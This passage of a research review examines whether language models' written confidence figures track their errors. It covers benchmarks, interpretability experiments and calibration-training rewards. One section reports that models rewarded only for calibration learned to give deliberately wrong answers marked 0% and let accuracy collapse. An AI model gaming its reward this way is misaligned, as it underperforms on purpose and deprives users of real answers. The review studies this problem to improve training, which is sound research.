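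The model's figures averaged 91.9% for supported claims and 83.0% for contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.884. That AUROC is better than for any written rating in the older studies of prose, but it is very uncertain because only five claims were false, so each accounts for a fifth of it. One of the five had a figure of at least 90%. Excluding the undecided claims, 94% were true and the average figure was about 91%, so the model was, if anything, slightly underconfident. If all the undecided claims were counted as false, it would be overconfident by several points.

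A model that may choose any five facts about a person will tend to choose safe ones. That is good for the reader, but it makes this an easier test than a full biography, in which the model has to fill several paragraphs. The old results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, and near-perfect figures on trivia may not carry over to those models' long answers.

### Finding the errors inside one answer

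Most of these AUROCs pool claims from many answers, which can greatly overstate how well a model separates true claims from false ones within a single answer. Suppose half the claims are about well-known people and half are about obscure people, and a model writes 80% after every claim in the first group and 16% after every claim in the second, matching ChatGPT's accuracy for each group in Min and colleagues' data. The pooled AUROC would be 0.82, but the AUROC within any single biography would be 0.5, because every claim in it has the same figure.

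Amit and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC with SALT, their set of long tasks with exact answers. A program generates each task along with its correct output. The six main tasks are:

- multiplying two matrices;
- computing a Kronecker product, a larger matrix made by multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of another;
- predicting the output of a piece of code;
- working out which logical variables are true or false from a set of formulas;
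- replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner;
- listing all the words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order.

The tasks contain about 55,000 separately graded items, such as one number in a matrix or one DNA letter. The researchers tested over 50 models, from very small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models did poorly on long output even when each step was trivial. Swapping DNA letters only requires applying a fixed rule, but the models got an average of 37.8% of items right on that task, compared with 68.0% for predicting the output of code.

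For many of the models, the AUROC within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. At the lower end, wrong items got slightly higher confidence than right ones. Results were better for larger units, such as a whole row of a matrix, when the researchers pooled these units across answers. Bouchard and colleagues found the reverse for prose, where single claims were easier to judge than sentences. The difference may be because errors in SALT tend to come in runs, so a row is often mostly right or mostly wrong, while a sentence in a biography often mixes true claims with a false one.

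SALT also found that confidence scores computed from token probabilities beat those obtained by asking the model, for both calibration and discrimination, across models and tasks. The sum of the logarithms of an item's token probabilities discriminated best. The scores obtained by asking were either a number that the model wrote in a second reply or the probability of the token "True", so neither was an inline figure. For the calibration result, the researchers converted token-based scores into probabilities with a correction fitted to labelled examples of the same task, which an ordinary reader doesn't have. Without a correction, the calibration error of the average token probability rose steadily from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to over 0.5 near the end.

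Reasoning made the models more accurate but their errors harder to spot. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same design and size, one of them trained to reason before answering, and also prompted ordinary models to reason step by step. Both changes increased the share of correct items and lowered AUROC. The size of the drop in AUROC is unclear. It is a relative drop of 23.3% in the main results, but an appendix lists a median of about 5% for reasoning models, and 11.6% for reasoning models that were also prompted to work step by step. Calibration improved, but in a statistical analysis the researchers attributed this to the higher accuracy and found no separate benefit from reasoning.

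These losses concern scores computed from the final answer, chiefly from its token probabilities, so they don't show that reasoning makes written figures worse. The biography results weakly suggest that it does. Of the five models that Bouchard and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons by default, had the lowest AUROC and the highest calibration error for written confidence on claims. But it differs from the others in many ways besides reasoning. A reader might still prefer a model that makes half as many errors, even if each one is harder to detect.

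### When one error leads to another

A claim's position may matter as well as its content. In SALT, models were more accurate early in an answer than late, and earlier mistakes predicted later ones. When 15% of the preceding items were wrong, the next item was right about half the time.

That pattern could arise because some tasks are harder than others, so the researchers ran an experiment on the DNA task. They took a model's partial answer, replaced some correct letters with wrong ones or wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model generate the next letter again. Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting errors made it more likely, but adding them had at least twice the effect. Errors anywhere in the answer mattered more than errors in the last ten letters alone. According to the fitted curves, a letter near the start of an answer had a 92% chance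 of being correct if all the letters before it were right and a 25% chance if they were all wrong.

Length had a separate effect, but about 95% of the loss associated with it had occurred by the 67th letter. The researchers didn't vary length experimentally, so this result is weaker than the one about errors.

If something similar happens in prose, the probability given for a late claim should depend on whether the earlier claims were right. A model that starts a biography with the wrong person's profession may go on to invent a career to match. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found that the confidence models gave when asked about their claims tended to fall as an answer went on, as it should if later claims are less accurate. Confidence measured by resampling was lowest in the middle, so the two methods differ on where a reader should be most careful.

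### How far do matrices and DNA resemble prose?

SALT gives the cleanest measurements of within-answer discrimination, but several features of its tasks probably make the figures look worse than they would in prose. One is the grading rule, which compares items by position. Suppose the correct list has ten different colours and a model leaves out the third. The next seven colours are then in the wrong place and count as errors, although the model identified each of them correctly. High confidence in those colours is reasonable in one sense, but it is wrong under the rule. Amit and colleagues tried a more forgiving comparison that aligns the two lists first. It changed the results for some tasks, but they kept the strict rule as the more realistic test. That seems right for a matrix or a program's output, but not for a biography, where omitting one fact doesn't make the later ones false.

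The items in a SALT task also tend to be about equally hard. Each entry in a matrix product takes the same kind of work, so a confidence score may have little to detect except slips in the calculation. Claims in prose vary more in difficulty. A biography mixes a person's nationality, which may appear in thousands of documents, with the year of a minor appointment, which may appear in one. A model that had learnt only that exact dates are more likely to be wrong than nationalities could get a useful AUROC within a single answer. Prose also lets a model omit what it doesn't know or state it vaguely, while a matrix needs a number in every place.

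Amit and colleagues checked whether their ranking of confidence methods held on two existing tests. It held fairly well on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, when they graded SALT by lines, with correlations of about 0.7. Agreement was weak on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The best method for long calculations is therefore not reliably the best for exam questions, and there is little reason to expect it to be the best for biographies. The case against written figures in prose has to rest mainly on the studies of prose, which found that resampling did better than written figures in models from 2024 and 2025.

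## What in the model produces the figure?

A figure such as the 70% after the *Aida* sentence could be a readout of something inside the model that varies with how likely the sentence is to be true, or it could be an imitation of the numbers people write after such sentences. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) take the second view in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, writing that a model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". Their paper does not test this claim. All three are affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and the paper argues for a rival type of model.

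A readout should change when the internal estimate changes, but not with things that have no bearing on truth, such as the tone of the conversation. An imitation should depend on wording and on what people usually say. A figure can also be a mix of the two. Finding the part of the network that controls the figure isn't enough to tell them apart, because some part must produce the number in either case. We also need to know what information that part carries.

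### Signs of imitation

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that four models gave their confidence only in multiples of five on five sets of questions, mostly between 80% and 100%, and suggests that they may be imitating people. This is weak evidence, since anyone with a genuine estimate might round it too. In the same study, telling models that they were "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" hardly changed the figures, which is a little surprising if the figures come from playing a part.

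Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested imitation more directly in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They mostly used OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the figure the model gave. They then estimated which texts had more influence on the figure by checking whether training on a text would push the model in the same direction as training it to write that figure.

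The texts about the subject had more influence in only about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, and in about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. So the larger model looks more like an imitator, but the result doesn't hold across models. The measure is also doubtful, because the results barely changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated figure out of the calculation. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the measure has little to do with the figure it is supposed to explain.

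### Where the signal forms

A better test is to intervene inside a model while it produces a figure. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, on trivia questions. Their prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's own short answer, a line break, instructions for choosing a confidence level, and a colon, after which the model wrote its choice.

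As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token and revises it over a series of layers. A token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request for a confidence level, so any confidence information there must have formed without the request. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, that information should first appear at the colon.

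The researchers ran several kinds of test:

1. They took the average difference between activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added it at the line break while the model processed other questions. Stated confidence rose, and it fell when they reversed the difference. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. The same intervention worked at the colon, but in later layers (30 to 35), and it did nothing one token after the line break.
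2. They replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages, so that the model could no longer assess the answer. In cases where confidence had been high, it dropped to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone brought back part of it.
3. They moved the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Confidence fell, although the second question and its answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. These effects went beyond the disruption from swapping activations between two equally confident answers, so the activation carries information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.
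4. Using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, they stopped the colon's activation from drawing on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the figures, no more than a control did. Stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%. Cutting off the line break from the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers.

These tests suggest that the model forms an assessment as soon as it finishes answering, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when it writes the figure. This can't be the only route, because most figures didn't change in the last test. With the longer prompt, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the instructions in between. Most of the findings held for a smaller Qwen model and for Magistral Small, which reasons before answering.

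The stored assessment is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activation explained 38%. Interventions where the model starts to generate its answer did not change the figure.

These results are strong evidence against the crudest form of imitation, in which a model picks a plausible number regardless of its answer. They don't show that the stored assessment is mainly about truth. Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average token probability. The assessment could partly measure how much an answer resembles things people say confidently. The answers were only a few words long, and nobody knows whether a model stores a separate assessment for each claim in a paragraph.

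### Confidence or commitment?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what the stated figure predicts. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate prompt, it then saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it answered and gave its rating.

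The rating predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across eight models and 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Confidence based on token probabilities showed no reliable gap between the two.

The gap could have an innocent explanation. If a model sends every answer rated above some threshold, its rating will predict that choice better than it predicts the truth, even if the rating is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without reasoning first, and removed from their stated confidence everything that token probabilities could predict. He also did the reverse. The median AUROCs for what remained were:

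| What remained | Predicting the later choice | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token-based confidence, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The part unique to the stated figure predicted what the model would do with its answer, but not whether the answer was right. Similarly, just after Gemma 4 31B answered and before it saw the second prompt, its activations predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66.

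This counts against the figure being a simple readout of correctness. It doesn't favour imitation either, since the figure reflects something that also governs the model's behaviour. But calling that "commitment" may separate it too sharply from belief. Someone who firmly believes the *Aida* story would give it a high probability and also stand by it, so their figure would also predict commitment better than truth. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still be a kind of confidence. Either way, a high figure is better evidence that the model would give the answer again when free to decline than that the answer is true.

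### Does it matter whose answer it is?

If the figure measured only whether a claim is true, it shouldn't depend on who made the claim. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six open models and multiple-choice exam questions. They presented each possible answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

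Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The average difference was 18 points for written percentages, 27 points for a scale of words, and 16 points for the probability of the token "True". The difference for written percentages ranged from under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points in Qwen3 30B.

The researchers also found better calibration when they presented answers as the user's. But they tested all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered high figures would have improved calibration. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the lower figures were better for identifying the errors.

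The difference in confidence is still hard to explain if the figure reflects only how likely the answer is to be correct. The researchers had assigned the answers, including the wrong ones, so having given an answer was not evidence for it, as it might be when a model chooses its own answer, presumably the one it finds most probable. The model could in principle have assessed each answer on its merits. The result fits better with a figure that partly reflects the role of an assistant standing by its reply. The additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to strengthen this effect. Qwen3 30B's written percentages had an ECE of 0.40 before that training and 0.68 after it, in the chat format. Inline probabilities are exposed to the same bias, because the model always attaches them to its own claims.

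### Criticism, praise and a toaster

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight sets of multiple-choice and similar questions, the average correlation between the two across individual questions was 0.135, which means that one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

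Averaging both measures over all the questions in each test hid this, giving a correlation of 0.48. A model with higher token probabilities overall also tended to write higher figures, but that does little to identify which of its answers are wrong.

Part of the problem was that scores often bunched near the top of the scale, as in the film-review test, with some models mostly writing 8 or 10 out of 10. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, for example, the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22, and in the 14-billion-parameter versions the spread of stated scores fell by about 40%. In models tuned to follow instructions, the token probabilities also bunched, close to 1. More varied scores matched the ranking of the token probabilities better, but their values were often further from those probabilities.

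A low correlation with token probabilities doesn't by itself show imitation, because token probabilities are an imperfect measure of uncertainty and the experiments on Gemma suggest that stated confidence draws mostly on something else. The effects of tone are more informative. The researchers put remarks before the question, such as a complaint that the last answer was full of mistakes, the compliment "You are a genius", or a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Criticism, praise and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probabilities. Irrelevant remarks shouldn't affect a readout of correctness, and a good imitation of a person should become less confident after criticism, so neither hypothesis predicts the whole pattern. Asking the model to make its score reflect its final-layer probabilities didn't significantly help.

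Phrases in a model's reasoning may also affect the figure it gives. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases that went with higher or lower confidence in seven models. They mainly measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer option, not as a written figure, though a check using confidence taken from generated text gave partly similar lists of phrases. Unexpectedly, "maybe" and "perhaps" went with higher confidence, and phrases about checking for mistakes went with lower confidence.

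To test whether the phrases cause the changes, the researchers told models to avoid the five that raised confidence most. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Phi-4 mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 0.285 to 0.128. But telling it to use those phrases also lowered the ECE, to 0.132, and both instructions reduced the error in five of the seven models. The presence of an extra instruction, or the accompanying changes in accuracy, must therefore explain part of the effect. The study shows that confidence is sensitive to superficial changes, but it doesn't isolate the phrases responsible.

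### How a real signal becomes a poor figure

A model can contain useful information about its errors and still write useless figures. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that 97.7% of the figures stated by Gemma 3 4B, a small model, were at or near the maximum, and that the figures had an AUROC of 0.554. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations at the end of its answer reached 0.837 at best, so most of the information was missing from the stated figures.

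Miao and Ungar (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They looked for directions in the model's activations, where a direction is a weighted sum of activations that rises and falls with some property. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B without chatbot training, one direction predicted how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04. The activations could therefore move far along the accuracy direction without changing the stated figure.

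The form of the request also mattered. When the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the cosine between the directions for confidence and accuracy, measured slightly differently, reached 0.26. When it answered and gave a rating together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions tended to oppose each other. This seems a reason to doubt inline probabilities, which a model writes along with its claims. But it may not apply to better models, since the figures that Meyer and colleagues requested along with short trivia answers separated right answers from wrong ones very well.

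The accuracy signal that Miao and Ungar found is also limited because they recorded the activations before the model began its answer. The signal therefore mostly reflects how hard the question is for the model. It could justify lower figures throughout a biography of an obscure person, but it couldn't show which sentence is false.

The step that turns activations into a number can add its own bias. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about three billion parameters. They took wrong answers with high confidence, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases where this lowered the model's confidence. By comparing activations, they traced the inflated figures to a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Cutting 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed about three-quarters of the models' preference for high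 numbers over low ones in these selected cases.

They then replaced the outputs of the ten most important components with averages and tested the result on all the questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ECE on one dataset fell from 0.570 to 0.018, but the Brier score was still 0.161. A model that is right 20% of the time could get almost exactly these scores by writing 20% after every answer, as Writer A did with 80%. So the intervention may have removed the inflation without adding any information about which answers are wrong.

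Cacioli's experiment tests more directly whether the missing information can reach the figure. He had Gemma answer each of 2,000 questions ten times and converted the number of correct answers into a target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to write that target, using only questions whose most common answer was right, as specified in the plan he had registered in advance. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and the model had almost no examples of when to write a low figure. On new questions its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the study failed under the plan's criteria.

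Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so learning the format wasn't enough. The successful model wrote almost nothing but 5% and 95%. It was right on 77% of the answers it marked 95% and on 22% of those it marked 5%. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 percentage points. This second attempt wasn't part of the plan, so it needs replication.

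The paper describes this as distilling resampling consistency into a written figure, but the targets counted correct answers, which required an answer key. If the model repeated the *Aida* story ten times, its consistency would be perfect but its target would be 5%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to write figures that carry information about its errors, but not that agreement among its own answers is enough to teach it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a related result in Llama-3-8B, where calibration training mainly changed how late layers turn activations into figures rather than lowering confidence uniformly.

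The experiments fit best with the view that the figure partly reflects an internal assessment, which includes both how likely the answer is to be correct and how ready the model is to stand by it. The model's habits as an assistant and the wording of the prompt then raise the number. The model also tends to give the same few values, which hides much of the remaining information about that assessment.

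### Does a model have degrees of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally, and that models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven. Credences are normally states that help explain what someone does, and there is now some evidence of such states in models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B questions that it could decline to answer. It declined less often when they added a high-confidence direction to its activations, and more often when they reversed the direction.

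Keeling and Street warn that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not reveal what they are. A model could write well-calibrated figures by imitating a well-calibrated person. Stated figures and token probabilities also barely correlate from question to question, and the figure for an answer can change by 35 points depending on who seems to have given the answer. It is hard to say which number would be the model's credence. People are inconsistent too, so this doesn't rule out credences, but it makes it risky to read any one figure as a credence. The figures could be useful even if they don't express credences, just as a weather model's forecasts of a 70% chance of rain can be well calibrated though the model has no beliefs.

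## Can training make the figures informative?

Cacioli's second attempt added some of the missing information to a small model's figures, but only for short answers with one figure each. Long text is harder because every claim needs its own figure. Most attempts use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The results therefore depend heavily on the scoring formula, called the reward.

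### Why the honest figure earns the most

Suppose a claim has probability p of being true, given everything the model can tell about it, and the model writes the figure q. A squared-error reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so the honest figure, q = p, earns the most on average. A logarithmic reward has the same property. Under it, the model earns ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false. The expected reward is

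L(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope, as q increases, is

L′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected reward is highest when q equals p.

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic reward gives credit for separating true claims from false ones. In the ten-claim example, Writer A earns an average of −0.50 by putting 80% on every claim, while a writer who knew which two claims were false could earn almost 0.

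The logarithmic reward penalizes confident mistakes more harshly than the squared one. For a false claim marked 99%, the penalty is 4.6 under the logarithmic reward and 0.98 under the squared one. At 100% the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so designers usually keep the figures just above 0% and just below 100%.

All of this assumes that the claim is fixed. If the model reports its probabilities honestly, its expected logarithmic reward is −0.69 for a claim at 50% and close to 0 for a claim that is almost certainly true or almost certainly false. A model that also chooses its answer could therefore get a higher reward by writing something plainly wrong and marking it 0% than by giving an answer it is unsure of.

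Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied documents. When they rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell to almost zero.

One remedy is to add a point for each correct answer. With the squared-error reward, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct then has an expected total of p − p(1 − p) = p². This always rises with p, so the model gains by answering as well as it can. But if the squared error counts double, the total becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so a deliberate mistake marked 0%, which scores zero, beats an honest attempt. With that reward, accuracy on the hardest questions in one document test was 9.6%,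 compared with 21.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness. On the easiest questions the gap was smaller, 53.0% against 62.7%, as expected from the formula.

### Rewarding what a reader would predict

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of judging a model's training by a reader's forecasts. They call a model's long texts linguistically calibrated if someone who reads them can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This definition avoids having to split the text into claims or decide what a percentage after a compound sentence means, and it allows confidence to be expressed in words as well as numbers.

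Researchers trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, in two steps. In the first, an earlier version of the model wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and Claude 2 merged them into one, adding statements of confidence based on how many of the paragraphs made each claim. Training on these merged paragraphs taught the model to state confidence that roughly reflects how often it would make the same claim if it wrote about the topic repeatedly.

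The second step was reinforcement learning. The researchers turned each trivia question into a request for a paragraph. A simulated reader then listed the possible answers in the model's paragraph and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If a paragraph named only one candidate, the reader could not give any probability to the others, so the model learned to list alternatives. When asked about the book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples, the model gave 75% to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.

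With human readers, who were told to ignore what they already knew, the calibration error of the forecasts was 0.116. The first training step alone gave 0.163, which is a fairer comparison than the 0.404 for a model trained only to be accurate. That model's text included no statements of confidence, and its readers apparently took every answer as certain, since 0.404 is exactly the model's error rate.

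The gains were smaller on biographies, which the model had not seen in training. The calibration error of single claims was 0.301 after the first step and 0.266 after the second. GPT-4 had a lower error, 0.210, when simply asked to indicate its uncertainty with probabilities. The result may be weaker partly because each training paragraph came with just one question, so most of its claims never affected the reward.

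### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

LoVeC, by Zhang and colleagues, grades every sentence directly. The model writes a score from 0 to 10 after each one, and a fact-checker grades the sentence on the same scale. With both divided by 10, the main part of the reward is the average over all sentences of

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c),

where c is the model's score and f is the grade. This is the logarithmic reward with a grade in place of a plain true or false. By the same derivation, the best score is the grade the model should expect.

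The published code changes this formula slightly, rescaling the reward and raising it to the power 1.5 to widen the gap between good and bad results. Strictly, this means the reward is no longer proper. If a sentence has an 80% chance of being wholly true and is otherwise wholly false, the best figure to give becomes about 82%. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, the best score is still 8, so the change probably did little harm.

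Zhang and colleagues first trained each model on paragraphs that already carried the fact-checker's grades, so that it learned the format. They then compared two ways of continuing:

- In the reinforcement learning route, known as GRPO, the model writes a group of paragraphs with scores for the same request. A frozen copy of the original model, supplied with evidence, grades the sentences. Training then makes the paragraphs with above-average rewards more likely. The reward also includes a small bonus for factual accuracy and a penalty for a broken format.
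- In the preference route, known as DPO, the model first writes a paragraph without scores, and GPT-4o grades each sentence. The researchers make two copies with identical text. One has GPT-4o's grades as its scores, and the other has a random wrong score after every sentence. Training makes the first copy more likely relative to the second. Because the words are the same, the model can only learn from the numbers.

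Both routes used only the WildHallu collection for training. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on biographies, with both measures on a scale of 100:

| Method | Rank correlation | Calibration error (ECE-M) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 1.2 | 24.1 |
| Resampling consistency | 63.8 | 29.5 |
| Training on graded examples only | 58.9 | 26.1 |
| GRPO | 68.7 | 11.1 |
| DPO | 67.4 | 6.1 |

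When the trained models scored a fixed text instead of their own, the correlations were 64.7 and 65.6, and the calibration errors were 4.2 and 7.3. So after training, a model could write, in a single pass, scores that ranked sentences about as well as resampling did and were much better calibrated. Gemma-2-9B improved in a similar way.

Training on graded examples produced most of the improvement in ranking, raising the correlation from 1.2 to 58.9 without any reinforcement learning. The later training mainly corrected how high or low the scores were overall. This fits the evidence that models contain information about their errors that their figures don't reflect without training.

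The scores still leave out some of that information. Averaging the DPO model's scores with resampling consistency raised the correlation on biographies from 67.4 to 72.5, and on PopQA from 62.6 to 70.3. But the average was worse calibrated on both, so anyone who wanted probabilities would have to correct it.

The choice of reward mattered less than the theory might suggest. On WildHallu, with the text fixed, the logarithmic reward gave a correlation of 57.0 and a calibration error of 2.5, the squared reward gave 55.1 and 8.7, and plain distance between score and grade gave 54.3 and 10.8. Plain distance rewards exaggeration when a claim is simply true or false, but the fact-checker's grades include many values in between. The best score under plain distance is then the median grade, which is fairly sensible to report.

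Even with a good correlation, a false claim can get a high score. In a sample answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US Supreme Court case on expert testimony, the DPO model gave only 5 to a false statement that every state had to adopt the ruling. But it gave 8 to another false claim, that a panel of scientific advisers now evaluates expert evidence. The last sentence of the same answer correctly assigns this role to the trial judge, with a score of 10. A reader who checked only the lowest score would have caught one of the two errors.

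The correlations also pool sentences from many answers and partly reflect which subjects the model knows. When Zhang and colleagues averaged scores and grades over each biography, they found higher correlations of 77 and 78. They don't report how well the scores rank sentences within one biography.

On short trivia answers, which were not part of its training, LoVeC's AUROC was 0.69 with GRPO and 0.71 with DPO, up from 0.50 for the untrained model. Another system, trained on trivia questions with about thirty times as many examples, reached 0.86. LoVeC's ability transferred, but much of it was lost. The model trained only on graded examples had the lowest calibration error on this test, 2.0%, but an AUROC of 0.56, so its figures were about right on average but did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

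### CURE: claims first, then the answer

Whole sentences leave it unclear what a score measures. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, avoid this by having a model reason about a question, list separate claims with a probability on each, and only then write the answer. Their system, CURE, can drop claims below a threshold, which they set at 80%, and it prints the probabilities of the remaining claims in the final text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

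1. The model learned the format from about 3,000 examples. A fact-checking program searched for evidence on each claim, and a larger model rewrote the probabilities to match: above 80% for supported claims, about 50% for undecided ones and close to 0% for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then encouraged claims that were relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
2. For calibration, the model answered each question four times. The researchers took the answer with the worst Brier score and had the larger model correct the probabilities and the reasoning about them, leaving the claims alone. The model then learned to prefer the corrected version, by the same preference method as in LoVeC.
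3. For factuality, the model earned 0.4 for every true claim and lost 0.6 for every false one. This reward applied only to the words of the claims, so that it wouldn't disturb the probabilities.

FactBench is a set of questions that tend to produce false statements. Results there and on biographies changed as follows:

| Stage | FactBench AUROC | FactBench ECE | Biographies AUROC | Biographies ECE |
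|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from token probabilities | 0.541 | 0.162 | 0.691 | 0.124 |
| Format examples | 0.563 | 0.137 | 0.620 | 0.361 |
| Format reinforcement learning | 0.605 | 0.157 | 0.618 | 0.438 |
| Calibration | 0.648 | 0.159 | 0.688 | 0.195 |
| Factuality | 0.667 | 0.136 | 0.676 | 0.189 |

On FactBench, discrimination improved at every stage, but calibration hardly changed after the first examples. An AUROC of 0.667 still means that a false claim gets a higher figure than a true one in about a third of pairs.

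On biographies, the finished model's written figures had worse calibration error and AUROC than the base model's token probabilities. Liu and Wang attribute the base model's good calibration to its low accuracy and uniformly low confidence. That could explain its lower calibration error, but not its slightly higher AUROC, which depends only on the order of the figures. The finished model's Brier score was also worse, at 0.268 compared with 0.239, and writing 50% after every claim would have scored 0.25.

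The first row of the table is an imperfect baseline for CURE, because it is for a different kind of figure and the two models were rating different claims. If we compare only written figures, the later stages cut the calibration error on biographies from 0.361 to 0.189. Much of that improvement came from correcting overconfidence that the format examples and the first round of reinforcement learning had left behind.

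The method also worked on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Its AUROC rose from 0.512 to 0.661 on FactBench and from 0.513 to 0.672 on biographies.

### Why training everything at once failed

Liu and Wang also tried the more obvious approach of rewarding true claims and good figures together. Each claim earned

z + 1 − (z − q)² − 0.6,

where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. For a single answer, Tan and colleagues found that a sum of this kind works. In long text, about 95% of the figures ended up above 90%, whether or not the claims were true. The AUROC on FactBench was 0.608, almost the same as the 0.605 before this training.

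Part of the explanation is that the model became more accurate during training. When most claims are true, giving every claim a very high probability scores nearly as well as assigning probabilities carefully. But giving more weight to the rarer false claims barely helped. In the largest version of the experiment, the AUROC went from 0.620 to 0.621.

Liu and Wang's other explanation is that the reward for good figures is small compared with the noise. Take a claim with an 80% chance of being true that the model marks 95%. Lowering the figure to 80% would raise the expected reward by only 0.15², or about 0.02. But at 95%, the reward is 1.9 higher if the claim turns out true than if it turns out false. GRPO compares whole answers, which contain many such claims, so the answers with the highest rewards are usually those with more true claims, and their figures are reinforced whether good or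 bad. Comparing 16 answers per question instead of four raised the AUROC only to 0.620.

Preference pairs avoid this problem because both responses in a pair contain the same claims. In CURE, the preference method gave an AUROC of 0.648, while GRPO with a reward for calibration alone gave 0.602. But GRPO worked about as well as preference pairs in LoVeC, so its failure in CURE can't be a general property of the algorithm. LoVeC gave accuracy only a small bonus, used the harsher logarithmic penalty and had graded labels, and any of these could account for the difference.

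In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify a further obstacle, which arises even with one figure per answer. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model writes. They prove that how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from a figure is proportional to how often the model already writes it. The three models they examined put figures below 50% on fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems, so training could rarely reward a low figure.

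Training Qwen3-8B with a reward for correctness minus squared error lowered its ECE but didn't raise its AUROC. The model had shifted between a few high confidence figures until the average was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

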